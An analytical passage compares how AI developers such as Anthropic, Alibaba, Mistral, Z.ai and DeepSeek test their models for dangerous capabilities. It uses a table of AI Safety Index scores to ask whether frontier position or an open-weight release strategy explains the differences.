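Anthropic can afford a large testing programme. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its sales had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. Alibaba is also rich, but it had published no dangerous-capability tests of its flagship by June 2026. Running such tests costs little. At the prices AISI used, ten runs of its simulated network attack would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Designing good tests and hiring people who can interpret them cost far more, so lack of money may still hold back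 a small start-up.

There is little evidence on safety staff. xAI's apparent lack of a safety team is consistent with its poor grade, but the Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba had people working on safety in both its Qwen and security teams. Alibaba still did not publish tests for severe risks.

Business customers could push a developer to test more, since they suffer some of the harm when a model fails. But Mistral, in a statement to Axios, answered criticism of its safety practice by citing customers' ability to add their own controls, which is evidence against this effect.

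Founders' beliefs could explain why Anthropic wrote a framework in 2023, before its models were very dangerous, and why Mistral had none three years later. But leaders' public statements are an unreliable measure of their beliefs. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements about safety from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

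### What would separate capability from release strategy

The companies in the AI Safety Index fall into three groups when classified by their position in October 2026 and the flagship the institute graded. The averages below are new calculations from the July grades. The domain figures are approximate because they come from letter grades.

| | Leading and closed | Trailing and closed | Trailing and open |
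|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, Alibaba, xAI | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Overall score | 2.32 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.33 | 1.13 | 0.23 |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Leading closed developers score 1.37 points higher overall than trailing closed developers, which score only 0.39 points higher than trailing open ones. Position at the frontier would then account for nearly four fifths of the gap between the leading closed and trailing open developers, and release strategy for the rest. But the rest may reflect country instead, because Meta and xAI account for all of the trailing closed group's advantage in risk assessment and frameworks, and Alibaba, the group's only Chinese member, has the same grades as Z.ai in all three domains.

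This is the strongest evidence that capability explains the difference. But as with every comparison involving the three leaders, anything else they have in common could explain the grades equally well, such as being among the first to write safety frameworks. A closed developer that trailed the field but tested as thoroughly as Anthropic would show that a company can be careful without a leading model. Meta comes closest to this, with an overall score of 1.32.

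The table has no column for developers that lead the field and publish their weights, because there are none. AISI has found closed models better at hacking than open-weight ones since it began tracking them in 2023. If a developer published the weights of the world's best model, testing it as thoroughly as Anthropic tests Claude would favour capability as the explanation, while testing it no more than Mistral tests its models would favour openness or the company's own attitude.

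GLM-5.3 is a partial test of the capability explanation, since it briefly led at finding software flaws. Z.ai took more care with it than with earlier models, as that explanation predicts. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that its access restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The model's capability may have prompted Z.ai to add safeguards, but the decision to publish the weights limited how long they could last.

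Developers' own policies make a fuller test less likely, and one may never happen. DeepSeek's policy is to withhold, by default, the weights of any model that matches the leading closed models in a dangerous skill. If other open developers adopt similar rules, they will keep their most dangerous models closed, and the most capable models will remain closed partly because of their capabilities.
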